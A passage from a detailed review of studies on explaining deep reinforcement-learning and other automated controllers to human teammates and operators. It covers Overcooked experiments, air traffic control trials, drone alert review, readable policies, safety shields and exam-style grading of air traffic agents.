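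The agent reconsiders its subtask at every time step, and pilot users found a continuous display overwhelming. The researchers therefore limited messages to moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the person was blocking the agent's path, and left at least six seconds between messages. Of the 38 participants, 14 saw the messages as text, 10 heard them and 14 received none.

The control group averaged 125 points and the group with explanations 114, a difference that was not significant (*p* = .136). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for people like the participants, who were mostly experienced gamers, but the result does not prove that explanations did harm.

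People who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points per session, compared with 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for the control group. These differences were not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. But if the groups with explanations improved faster and still finished no higher, they must have started lower, and some of their improvement may have been recovery from an early distraction. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later sessions. The agent also sometimes changed its subtask halfway, so a message that was accurate when it appeared no longer matched what the agent did.

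### A readable policy and an editable one

Looking at a policy between rounds avoids the problem of divided attention. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried this in Overcooked with 50 people in five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the partners to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately but earned more for soups with mixed ingredients, which were easier to make together.

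| Group | AI's policy | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person changed the tree |
| Retraining | Decision tree | The AI trained for five minutes, then the person saw the tree |
| Viewing | Decision tree | The person saw the unchanged tree |
| Hidden tree | Same tree as the viewing group | The person saw nothing |
| Neural network | Neural network | The person saw nothing |

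The researchers produced the trees by training tree-shaped networks with reinforcement learning, making each branching point depend on a single feature, and removing branches that could never matter. The finished trees had only two or three end points. Each end point gives probabilities for several actions, such as fetching an onion, so a person who reads the tree correctly still cannot always predict the next move.

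The viewing and hidden-tree groups differ only in whether people could see the AI's policy tree, so comparing them is the clearest test of explanation in the experiment. Seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit, but ten people per group may be too few to detect a small one. The trees were also so simple that people in the hidden-tree group may have learned how the AI behaved just by playing with it.

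In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only view it, and they improved significantly over the four rounds. People who already knew about decision trees improved more than others. Opinions of the editing interface ranged from good to poor. The gain from editing differs from the one in the CAMEL study because the editors changed the controller itself, and being able to read the policy was useful because they could then change it.

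The neural network beat every tree group in the first kitchen and all except the editing group in the second. But it was already the better player with simulated partners, scoring 403 and 295 in the two kitchens compared with 315 and 171 for the trees, so the result does not show that people work better with a partner they cannot understand. Understanding the trees did not make up for their lack of skill here, which complicates a suggestion by Druce and colleagues that a simpler and less capable AI may make a better teammate because people can understand it.

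In the second kitchen, two scripted cooks scored 408 when they shared ingredients and 306 when they worked separately. The human teams, even those with the network, came nowhere near 408. Paleja and colleagues argue that current training produces agents that work alongside a person without collaborating. In their demonstration in another kitchen, a human played with an existing agent trained to cooperate with people. When the human put ingredients on the middle counter for the agent to collect, the agent froze for about 80% of the rest of the game and the team scored 0. When the human adapted and each player carried their own ingredients, the team scored 40. The human had learned the agent's preferred strategy through repeated play, which a sentence of explanation before the first game might have made unnecessary.

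### Before, during or after the task

None of these experiments gave people the same explanation at different times, so none can isolate the effect of timing. A briefing before the task takes a few minutes and requires no attention during it. In the robot-driving experiment by Conlon and colleagues, performance improved when people were briefed on the robot's own estimate of how well it would do. But a briefing can cover only conditions that someone has foreseen.

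A review after a mission can't help with that mission, but it can serve as a briefing for the next one. CAMEL's review took far more of people's time than a short report and needed an experimenter, but it left players free to concentrate on the game while playing. The Overcooked viewing group also saw its explanation between rounds and gained nothing, so giving people time to read is not enough. CAMEL's review showed players when to take a squad back, whereas the Overcooked group saw a small tree describing a fairly steady partner, which may not have given them any ideas for playing differently.

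Newer software could make reviews possible without an experimenter. For *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, Gu, Siu and colleagues (2024) built a tool that plays the human's and the AI's views of a Minecraft mission side by side, with the AI's decision points marked on a timeline. The user can stop the replay and ask the language model GPT-4, for example, why the AI kept chopping wood when there was already enough. GPT-4 answers from a log of events and a written description of how the AI makes decisions, without access to the video, so a wrong description could lead to a convincing but false answer. Gu and colleagues propose a test in which people play three missions with or without the tool, while the researchers introduce random errors into the AI's perception, decisions or actions. They report no results from such a test.

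Explanations given during the task can address unforeseen events, but reading them takes attention away from the task. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts rarely asked for explanations, mainly because of time pressure, and found them useful mostly in retrospect. When they did ask, it was usually because the agent had disagreed with their first decision. Longer explanations may be worth reading when the main task is to judge the AI's advice. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosing spacecraft faults with an AI adviser benefited most from the more advanced explanations when the diagnosis was uncertain.

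An experiment in a simulator can measure these benefits and drawbacks together. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares how types of explanation affect performance, workload, trust, situational awareness and preference. Together, these measures could show whether people prefer a display that slows them down, as they did in Minecraft. However, "autonomy" can mean fixed rules as well as a learned policy, so the title alone is not enough to treat the study as evidence about deep RL.

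For the drone that relies on the shoreline, it would make sense to teach the operator about the problem before take-off, using replays of flights in clear air and in fog. In flight, the display could then show a warning, "shoreline lost", only when the shoreline starts to disappear.

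## Trials with air traffic controllers, pilots and drone operators

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, game players or online volunteers. An air traffic controller has trained for years, is responsible for the outcome and often has a plan within seconds of seeing a problem. This expertise could make explanations more useful, because experts can spot a bad reason, or less useful, because they can judge the advice without an explanation.

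The trials with trained staff mostly suggest that explanations are less useful, at least during live work. But few of these trials involved deep RL, and only one showed staff the reasons for a deep RL policy's choices. The trials without deep RL used conventional algorithms, rules or other kinds of machine learning, so they show how professionals respond to explained advice, but not how well anyone can explain a deep network to them. Mehmeti and colleagues intended their no-fly-zone DQN for air traffic controllers, but interpreted its explanations themselves, using a sample flight.

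### Explaining a DQN to flow managers

The exception is part of a European project called TAPAS. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a DQN for flow managers, who check the next day's flights for sectors of airspace where traffic will exceed capacity and hold some flights on the ground to prevent it. The software treats each flight as an agent that can add up to ten minutes to its own delay at each step of a simulated day. A decision tree imitates the DQN and explains its decisions by showing what counted towards a flight's delay and what would have counted towards a different decision.

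Staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service, spent one day learning the tools and two days using them on traffic from busy days in 2019. They considered the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to find. They said that during normal work they would not consult the step-by-step account of how the algorithm reached its solution, but that it would probably be useful in training and certification. They were more interested in a proposal's effects, such as how much delay it would save and how many flights it would involve.

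They also wanted this information for whole sectors, while the tree explained the delays of single flights. Even a perfectly accurate tree would not have answered their main question. Flow managers normally deal with one sector at a time, but the DQN dealt with all the overloaded sectors together, so staff had to accept or reject each proposal as a whole.

The staff were willing to let the system act on its own with few explanations, provided it was effective. They already trust the CASA algorithm to allocate delays because it solves the problem, even though it is a black box to them.

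TAPAS also tested a deep RL system for resolving *conflicts*, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close. The usual minimum separation is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The display showed which aircraft were involved, when and how closely they would pass, and a ranked list of possible actions. The team left out reasons for the actions because air traffic controllers would have little time to read them.

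Participants said this was enough, and that more information would not necessarily have added to what they could see from experience. They tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if those solutions resolved the conflict. When the team made the system malfunction, the participants noticed and took over in every run. They worried that only monitoring such a system would erode the skills needed to take over, but a three-day trial is too short to test for that.

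Valle and colleagues collected these findings through questionnaires, observation and discussion. They do not say how many people took part, and they did not compare people who saw explanations with people who did not. The trials therefore show what staff said they wanted, but cannot show whether the explanations helped them. The flow managers' approval of the explanations is also not evidence that the tree correctly described how the DQN made its decisions.

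### Explained advice or familiar advice

Advice may also be easier to accept if it resembles what the person would have done. An earlier project, MUFASA, tested this without machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that sixteen air traffic controllers received advice that was secretly a replay of their own earlier solutions. They accepted it more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster than they did with advice that differed from their solutions.

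But advice that only repeats a person's plan cannot improve it. Westin and colleagues point out that AI advice has to differ from people's preferences to achieve its potential, and they expected explanations to help most when it does. Their project, MAHALO, varied the advice's fit with people's preferences and its explanation separately. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* nicknames the combinations, so that explained advice, for example, is "Perfect AI" when it is familiar and "Peculiar AI" when it is strange. The paper describes familiar advice as "the right thing", although a person's habits are not always the best solution.

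Thirty-four air traffic controllers took part in MAHALO. The researchers excluded two because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 17. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* mentions 35 participants, and the 1,296 solutions in the training data would come from 36 people if each solved the planned 36 conflicts. The totals may differ because some people completed only the first stage.

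In that first stage, participants solved six different conflicts six times each, with the airspace rotated so that they would not recognise the repeats. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that detected conflicts and advised turning one of the aircraft. The advice came from three sources:

- *Group advice* came from a neural network that had learned from the participants' recorded solutions. This is supervised learning, not RL.
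- *Personal advice* was meant to come from a similar network for each participant, but there were too few data. The researchers instead looked for consistent patterns in how each person had solved the same conflict.
- *Optimised advice* ignored the participants' solutions. A conventional algorithm chose the turn by treating other aircraft like repelling electric charges and the destination like an attracting one. An RL agent adjusted the algorithm's settings, such as how far apart to keep the aircraft.

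Each kind of advice appeared with three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that other aircraft ruled out, and the highest added text giving the intended distance between the two aircraft. These displays explained the purpose of the advice, not how a network or an RL agent produced it.

Everyone experienced all nine combinations in two conflicts, one with the aircraft's paths at an angle of 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. In Italy, participants could alter the advice but not reject it. The source of the advice mattered, but in a different way each time:

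| Conflict | Advice with the highest agreement ratings | What participants generally did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Accepted optimised advice unchanged; slightly altered the rest |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised | Accepted personal advice unchanged; often altered the rest |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group | Accepted both unchanged; often altered optimised advice |

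Part of the reason is that the optimised advice differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came early and suggested a small turn, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles between aircraft. In Sweden, it came later, with a target of about 10.5 nautical miles. The personal advice was also unreliable, because it was based on only six solutions per conflict and most participants had not been consistent. In the first Italian conflict, participants rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was.

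The results look more consistent when the advice is grouped by people's ratings of similarity instead of by its labels. In all three conflicts with a clear difference in agreement, people agreed most with the advice they rated as most like their own. But they gave both ratings at the same time, so liking a piece of advice may have made them more inclined to say they would have done the same.

The separation distances people chose in the first stage are better evidence, because the researchers recorded them weeks before the advice appeared. Westin and colleagues divided the participants in each country into those whose usual distance was closer to the optimised advice and those whose distance was farther away. In the second Italian conflict, with the full explanation, the typical person in the closer group left the advised distance unchanged, and the typical person in the farther group changed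 it by 2.57 miles. In the second Swedish conflict, the changes were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

Each of these groups had only seven or nine people, and the researchers made many comparisons. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts allow 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. The paper lists eleven significant results, ten of which favour the closer group, so there is probably a real effect, though its size is uncertain.

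The level of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure. In the second Italian conflict, fuller explanations raised agreement with the group advice but lowered it for the personal and optimised advice. In general, responses tended to be slightly worse with more explanation. Westin and colleagues suggest that stating the intended distance helped people notice that they would have preferred a different one.

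That could be a good thing. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's summary on the European Commission's CORDIS site, argues that transparency should lower people's acceptance of a poor algorithm and raise it for a good one. But MAHALO included no advice known to be bad, so it could not test whether explanations helped people reject bad advice.

MAHALO also cannot show whether familiar or explained advice leads to better control. Participants responded faster to personal than to group advice in one of the four conflicts. In another, workload rose as the advice became less personal, although no single pair of conditions differed significantly. None of the seven measures recorded whether the final solution was safer or more efficient. The results do suggest that experienced staff have preferences that an explanation does not easily change. Westin and colleagues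 propose letting them adjust the separation distance within the limits of a system that otherwise optimises its advice.

### The same 21 people, with opposite results

Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three displays for a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of routes, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. This is a search method, not RL or a trained network. The study had 21 participants. The abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the method section lists 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training.

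The plain display showed the proposed routes and the orders to give. The heat map added green and red areas showing where the routes the algorithm had explored were safe or unsafe. The storyboard showed the solution in steps, with a less efficient alternative and the latest point at which it would still work. For each conflict, participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, studied one of the displays for up to a minute, and drew the solution they wanted to use.

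They found the plain display significantly more acceptable than the heat map (*p* = .033) or the storyboard (*p* < .001). In interviews, all 11 experts preferred it, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. This matches Paleja and colleagues' finding that explanations slowed experts down in Minecraft, although the evidence here is only the experts' own impression.

The extra information also did not make people feel they understood the reasons better. In difficult conflicts, the average rating for the statement "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" was 3.44 out of 5 with each of the three displays. It is unclear which participants gave these ratings, because most of the averages in the paper's tables are possible for nine people but not for 21.

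*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly describes the same experiment as the earlier paper, although its result seems to be the opposite. It reports that people were more willing to use the system with the heat map than with the plain display (*p* = .048). The algorithm and displays are the same in both papers, and the participants match in number, sex, average age and professional background. The two papers should therefore count as one trial.

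The papers still disagree even though both combine answers to the same two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking its interface. In the earlier paper, the answers averaged 3.22 and 3.78 with the plain display, and 2.23 and 2.67 with the heat map. If both papers analysed the same answers, at least one has the direction of the preference wrong. For the experts, a preference for the plain display is more believable, because Cartocci and colleagues also report in their own summary of the interviews that experts favoured it.

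Their new evidence is an estimate of mental workload from electrodes on the scalp. They divided one type of brain activity at the front of the head by another type farther back. Estimated workload was lower with the heat map (*p* = .034) for both experts and students. The effect was small and is hard to interpret, since participants had said that the heat map took longer to analyse. Participants also worked on one conflict at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how the heat map would affect workload in a sector full of traffic.

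Expertise made a clearer difference than the displays did. Whichever display they saw, students were more willing than experts to use the system and expected it to help their work more. In the interviews, experts tended to compare the system's proposal with their own plan and assume theirs was better. Students were more likely to doubt their own solution when the system proposed another. This helps if the system is right, but it could also lead a student to abandon a correct plan.

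### When do air traffic controllers want a reason?

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries to imagine that an AI system had detected a conflict in a busy sector and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The controllers did not use a working system. The researchers described 11 goals and asked whether people would need an explanation to achieve each one.

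All eight participants wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven wanted one when they had to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the system, and six wanted one when it gave different advice in two situations that seemed alike. When the advice matched their own assessment, seven did not need an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on demand.

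Participants therefore wanted explanations most for tasks away from live traffic. They ranked safety as the most important of the 11 goals, and reports and communication with supervisors as the least important. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant overall.

Five of the eight did not think they would need an explanation if they distrusted the system because it was new to them. One said that distrust would make people sceptical of any explanation. This agrees with the view in TAPAS that trust comes mainly from seeing a system work. An explanation might still help sceptics find faults, even if it doesn't make them trust the system.

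Participants were more divided about cases where they disagreed with the system. Some said they would reject the advice and move on. Others said an explanation could change their decision if it revealed something they had missed. Both reactions are reasonable, but people who have overlooked a third aircraft don't know they need an explanation. One participant suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic. This would save time in routine cases, but it wouldn't help people who are too sure of their plan to press it. Interviews can reveal when staff would welcome an explanation, but finding out when they need one requires a trial with planted errors.

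### Seeing why the control is poor

In Project Bluebird, which includes the UK air traffic service NATS, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two working agents control simulated traffic (*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Hawk follows rules, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient flight plans. Neither is a deep RL policy. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe how both agents work and how instructors assess them with exercises used to train human staff.

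The display marks the "relevant aircraft", those that limit what the agent can safely do with a chosen flight. For Falcon, it also shows their planned routes. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so observers have to work out its intentions from a list of its recent instructions. Air traffic controllers think about traffic in the same terms, so they can compare the agent's judgement with their own without learning how the software works.

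In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The observers could see that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. The display helped them trace this decision to a specific misjudgement, but it did not help as much when Hawk kept steering a flight that could have gone back to its own route. They saw that this was poor control but could not tell why Hawk did it. Falcon's complete plans showed more of what it was going to do, but observers found them a lot to take in.

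Observers lost trust in an agent as they saw it repeat poor decisions. One described a growing "negativity" after an agent again failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. If an agent really did control traffic poorly, observers were right to trust it less. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets people decide whether to trust an agent but does not guarantee that they will trust it.

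These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't give the number of participants or compare the participants' judgements with an independent assessment of the agents' decisions. Applying the method to deep RL would also take an extra step. Hawk's rules identify the aircraft that pose a risk, so the display can show what Hawk is responding to. A deep network doesn't normally produce such a list, so someone would have to estimate it, for example with a perturbation method that removes one aircraft at a time, and then check that the estimate was faithful.

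### Explanations and the urge to check

An older NASA study, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, measured whether airline pilots checked the advice they received. All but one of the 12 pilots had flown for more than 10,000 hours. They acted as ground operators who had to divert six aircraft to other airports under time pressure. A planning algorithm, not a learned policy, recommended a runway for each aircraft by calculating risks from factors such as weather, terrain and runway length.

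At the lowest level of transparency, pilots saw only the recommendation and basic facts about it. The next level added the probability of landing successfully at the first attempt, and the highest added the reasons for that probability. Trust was lowest at the lowest level and highest when pilots saw the reasons. Pilots looked up the weather reports or approach charts behind a recommendation in 62–65% of cases at the lowest level, compared with 28–44% at the other two.

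Most of the change in behaviour seems to have come from the probability, since adding the reasons made no significant difference to how often pilots checked. The probability also helped pilots focus on high-risk aircraft. Without it, they looked at alternatives for about three-quarters of both high-risk and low-risk aircraft. With it, that share stayed about the same for high-risk aircraft but fell below 40% for low-risk ones.

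Checking less was safe in this study, so the result is weak evidence of calibrated trust. By the planner's own risk calculations, no option was better than its recommendation for any of the aircraft. Pilots therefore had no planted mistake to catch. The abstract says that agreement with the recommendations rose with transparency, but the results section reports no significant effect. The pilots trusted the planner more, but the study does not show that they made better decisions.

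A recent drone experiment did include wrong advice. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to review, after the event, alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The alerts came from a machine-learning classifier that combines many decision trees. It does not fly the drone, so the experiment did not involve explaining a flight controller. Participants needed experience with AI but not with operating drones.

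Each participant reviewed 20 alerts. The classifier had judged 14 of them correctly and six wrongly. One group saw no explanations. The second used a dashboard showing how much each measurement had contributed to the classifier's verdict and what would have changed it. The third could ask a language model about the same evidence in a chat. Participants answered before and after using the interface.

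| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the classifier was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but apparently mainly by persuading people to agree with a classifier that was usually right. They also made people more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, especially in the chat. Participants rated the chat as slightly more useful than the dashboard but made no better decisions with it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its fluent answers may have discouraged people from checking the evidence. Someone who accepted all of the classifier's 20 verdicts without reading anything would have been right 70% of the time, almost as often as the people who used the chat.

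## Choosing between explaining, redesigning and restricting the controller

An explanation does not change the controller. If tests have found a serious weakness, an organisation can instead replace the network with a policy that people can read, add a component that blocks dangerous actions, or use the controller only where it has proved reliable. It can also retrain the controller in more varied conditions or give it a list of objects instead of raw pixels, which reduced some of the losses in earlier tests. These measures depend less on the operator than an explanation does, because an explanation helps only if the operator reads it, believes it and acts on it. A component that stops the drone at the edge of the no-fly zone works even while the operator is looking at another screen.

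### Replacing the network with a readable policy

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can never be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which those are. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. When the inputs are few and meaningful, simple models often do about as well, and people who can read a model can find its mistakes and correct them.

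The argument about faithfulness is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be incomplete and still useful, as with the Pong agent and the opponent's paddle. Rudin's main examples also come from fields such as criminal justice and medicine, where a model typically makes one decision about one person. A drone's controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, perhaps from camera images.

The usual objection to readable policies is that they perform worse on large problems. *ReShap* describes earlier methods as struggling with large inputs and many actions. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off in air traffic control. They write that reinforcement learning performs well but is hard to verify and explain, while rule-based systems are easy to follow but rarely check that a manoeuvre will stay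 safe if the wind changes or a pilot responds late.

The results in *ReShap* partly support both sides. The researchers trained deep RL agents on three games, fitted readable models to the agents' recorded moves, and let those models play. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of the original agent's. The logistic regression uses formulas that add up weighted inputs to score each action.

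| Game and original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The trees matched the networks in two games played from images, but they may not solve the problem of scale, because each tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the picture, and nobody knows what those numbers stand for. The first split in one tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. When the researchers used a language model to put a decision into words, the explanation was only that feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. The trees are also too big to show in full, so the paper prints versions cut to three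 levels, but the reported scores are for the uncut trees.

Lunar Lander has eight inputs with plain meanings, such as height and speed of descent, so a person can read that the craft fires its main engine when it is falling too fast. The trees lost performance in this game, but the logistic regression kept 99.1% of the PPO agent's score with the same inputs. This fits Rudin's claim, which was about problems with meaningful inputs. Lunar Lander is also a much easier problem than flying by camera.

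In the open-book test in *ReShap*, 50 participants answered questions about four Ms. Pac-Man situations and rated their trust in the tree. The paper describes no comparison group, so the study cannot show that the tree helped. It is also unclear which tree participants used. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the worked example from the published tree uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less.

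Another way to get a readable controller is to write the rules by hand. Kent and colleagues do this with Mallard, an air traffic agent that picks from a list of standard solutions, such as moving two aircraft into parallel lanes. Before issuing an instruction, it simulates up to an hour of traffic with varying winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If the simulation shows a new conflict, it tries another solution. Each instruction can therefore be traced to a particular conflict and a known remedy. However, Mallard needs airspace with fixed lanes, so it is clear partly because its task is simpler. Its evaluation so far consists of walkthroughs with UK air traffic controllers and initial tests in simplified scenarios.

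An organisation should prefer a readable policy if it controls the system about as well as the neural network does, including in changed conditions, and if operators know what its inputs mean. The trees in Overcooked were readable and even editable, but mostly scored below the neural network. A readable policy can still contain a bad rule, as the tree in Pong did, but the rule is easier to find.

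### Blocking dangerous actions

A *shield* sits between the controller and the machine and removes unsafe actions from the list before the controller chooses. It needs a definition of what must never happen, such as entering the no-fly zone, and a model of how the drone moves. From these, software calculates the risk of each action:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

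*P(s,a,s′)* is the probability that action *a* takes the drone from state *s* to state *s′*, and *h* is the number of future steps the calculation covers. The risk of a state is the probability that the drone will enter the zone even if it always takes the safest possible action from then on.

Suppose the drone is near the zone and a gust hits it one time in ten. If it flies straight on, the point it reaches has a risk of 2% without a gust and 50% with one, so the total risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8%. If it turns north, the point it reaches has no risk without a gust and a risk of 10% with one, so the total is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With a limit of 5%, the shield allows the turn and blocks flying straight on, regardless of why the controller selected that action.

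The limit applies to each decision, not to the whole flight. A drone that took an independent 5% risk at each of 20 steps would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of entering the zone. A limit of zero avoids this accumulated risk, but in gusty weather it may leave the drone with no permitted action near the zone.

The calculation is also only as accurate as the model and the sensors. A shield that gets the drone's position from satellite navigation will stop the shoreline-following drone in fog, but one that uses the same camera as the controller will fail when the controller does.

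Shields are often as hard to read as neural networks, because they are usually huge tables of states and allowed actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns the table into small decision trees. One tree sorts states into four groups. In a safe state, every action is within the risk limit, and in a critical state only some are. In a dangerous state, no action is within the limit, so the shield allows only the least risky one. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

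Further trees explain the actions. In the paper's example, an operator asks why a vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed with an obstacle 4 metres ahead. The answer is that the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away, and only braking is allowed because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. If the vehicle kept its speed, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle at the next step, and even braking would then lead to a collision. The software builds this last part of the answer by collecting the most likely bad outcomes until their combined probability passes the limit.

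The table shows the sizes for simulated motorway driving and for keeping a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. A node is a question or an answer in a tree.

| Task | Table entries | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the state tree | Average nodes in an action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
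| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree, whether or not the tree is split. Splitting it helps a lot in the largest task, where a state tree and an average action tree together have about 102 nodes, compared with 555 for the single tree. In three of the six tasks, the two trees together are slightly larger than the single tree, though a reader follows only one path through each.

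The state tree reproduces the shield's sorting exactly, so it avoids the gap in faithfulness that Rudin objects to. But it explains the shield, not the controller's choices within it. If the shield allows both a left and a right turn, the trees don't show why the controller turned left. Rieder and colleagues use tree size as their only measure of explainability and leave a user study for later. Such a study matters because an exact and readable tree doesn't always help its users, and in Minecraft one made experienced players slower.

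A shield is a good choice when tests reveal a danger that engineers can define in measurable terms, such as distance from the zone, and when they can predict the machine's movements well. It does not fix a controller that performs its task poorly. For example, with a shield against enemies, the Amidar agent might have stayed safe but stood still.

### Staying within tested conditions

The Amidar agent, which played well only from the usual start, is a better candidate for restriction. Operators can keep a controller out of conditions where it fails without knowing why it fails, as long as someone recognises those conditions in time. A forecast may be enough to keep the drone on the ground on foggy days, though this means cancelling some flights. If fog can form during a flight, the drone needs an alarm to prompt the operator to take over.

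False alarms can make such a system worse than having no alarm. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 flights run into fog. On its own, the drone completes 95% of clear flights and 20% of foggy ones, while the operator completes 80% of flights in either condition. The alarm sounds on 90% of foggy flights, and the operator takes over whenever it sounds.

| False alarms on clear flights | Correct alarms | False alarms | Flights completed |
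|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm fitted | – | – | 935 |
| 1% | 18 | 10 | 944 |
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 938 |
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 931 |

A correct alarm raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points and a false one lowers it by 15. The alarm therefore raises the overall chance of success only if there are fewer than four false alarms for each correct one. Because fog is rare, a false-alarm rate of 10% is already too high. This calculation assumes that the operator obeys every alarm, which is optimistic when most are false. However, more false alarms are acceptable if flying into the zone is much worse than an ordinary failed mission.

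*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on Project Bluebird, proposes this kind of restriction for a PPO agent that advises an air traffic controller. Engineers would first map where the agent performs well. During use, software would warn of traffic unlike the training data, a sudden drop in the agent's estimate of future reward, or uncertainty in its choice of action. A warning would lead to closer supervision or a return to manual control.

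None of these signals is reliable enough to use without testing. According to the case study, a low estimate of future reward does not mean the agent will fail. A high estimate just before a failure is more worrying, and the Amidar agent produced one. The suggested detector for unusual traffic was designed for classifiers and would need adapting. A gap in the radar data might make the advice unreliable without any obvious sign.

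Handing over control also requires a person who is ready to take it. According to the case study, people who mostly monitor a system gradually lose track of the situation, even if they keep full authority over it. Restriction works best when the operator can decide before the flight, or when the machine can wait safely, for instance by hovering.

### Grading an agent like a trainee

Someone has to judge a controller's behaviour to know where it works, and a score may miss something that matters. Carvell and colleagues therefore adapted the exam that NATS, the UK air traffic service, gives its trainees. Their basic course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in invented airspace. Agents can practise on copies of these exercises, but the exam exercises stay hidden.

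In the exam, an agent controls traffic for three runs of 30 minutes. An instructor watches each run, marks safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, and writes a report. A separate assessor reads the reports and grades each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in every skill to pass. The exam leaves out radio communication and a trainee's more personal skills.

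To check the consistency of the marking, at least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and others by agents. The average rank correlation between their marks was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is far better than chance, but an agent's marks could still depend on the instructor. The marks were about as consistent for agents as for people.

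Hawk, the agent that follows rules, was unsatisfactory in every skill in January 2025. In August, after changes based on the reports, it was satisfactory in every skill except safety. The retest may have used the same three exercises, in which case some of the improvement could be specific to them. Falcon, which searches for efficient plans, passed only in coordination.

The safety grades are the most informative result. Both agents kept aircraft apart in their exams, so both would have received full marks if safety had been graded by counting near misses. Falcon's grade was still unsatisfactory, and the assessor criticised Hawk for similar reasons. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. One of Hawk's instructions was unsafe, and in six other cases it had not made sure that aircraft would stay apart.

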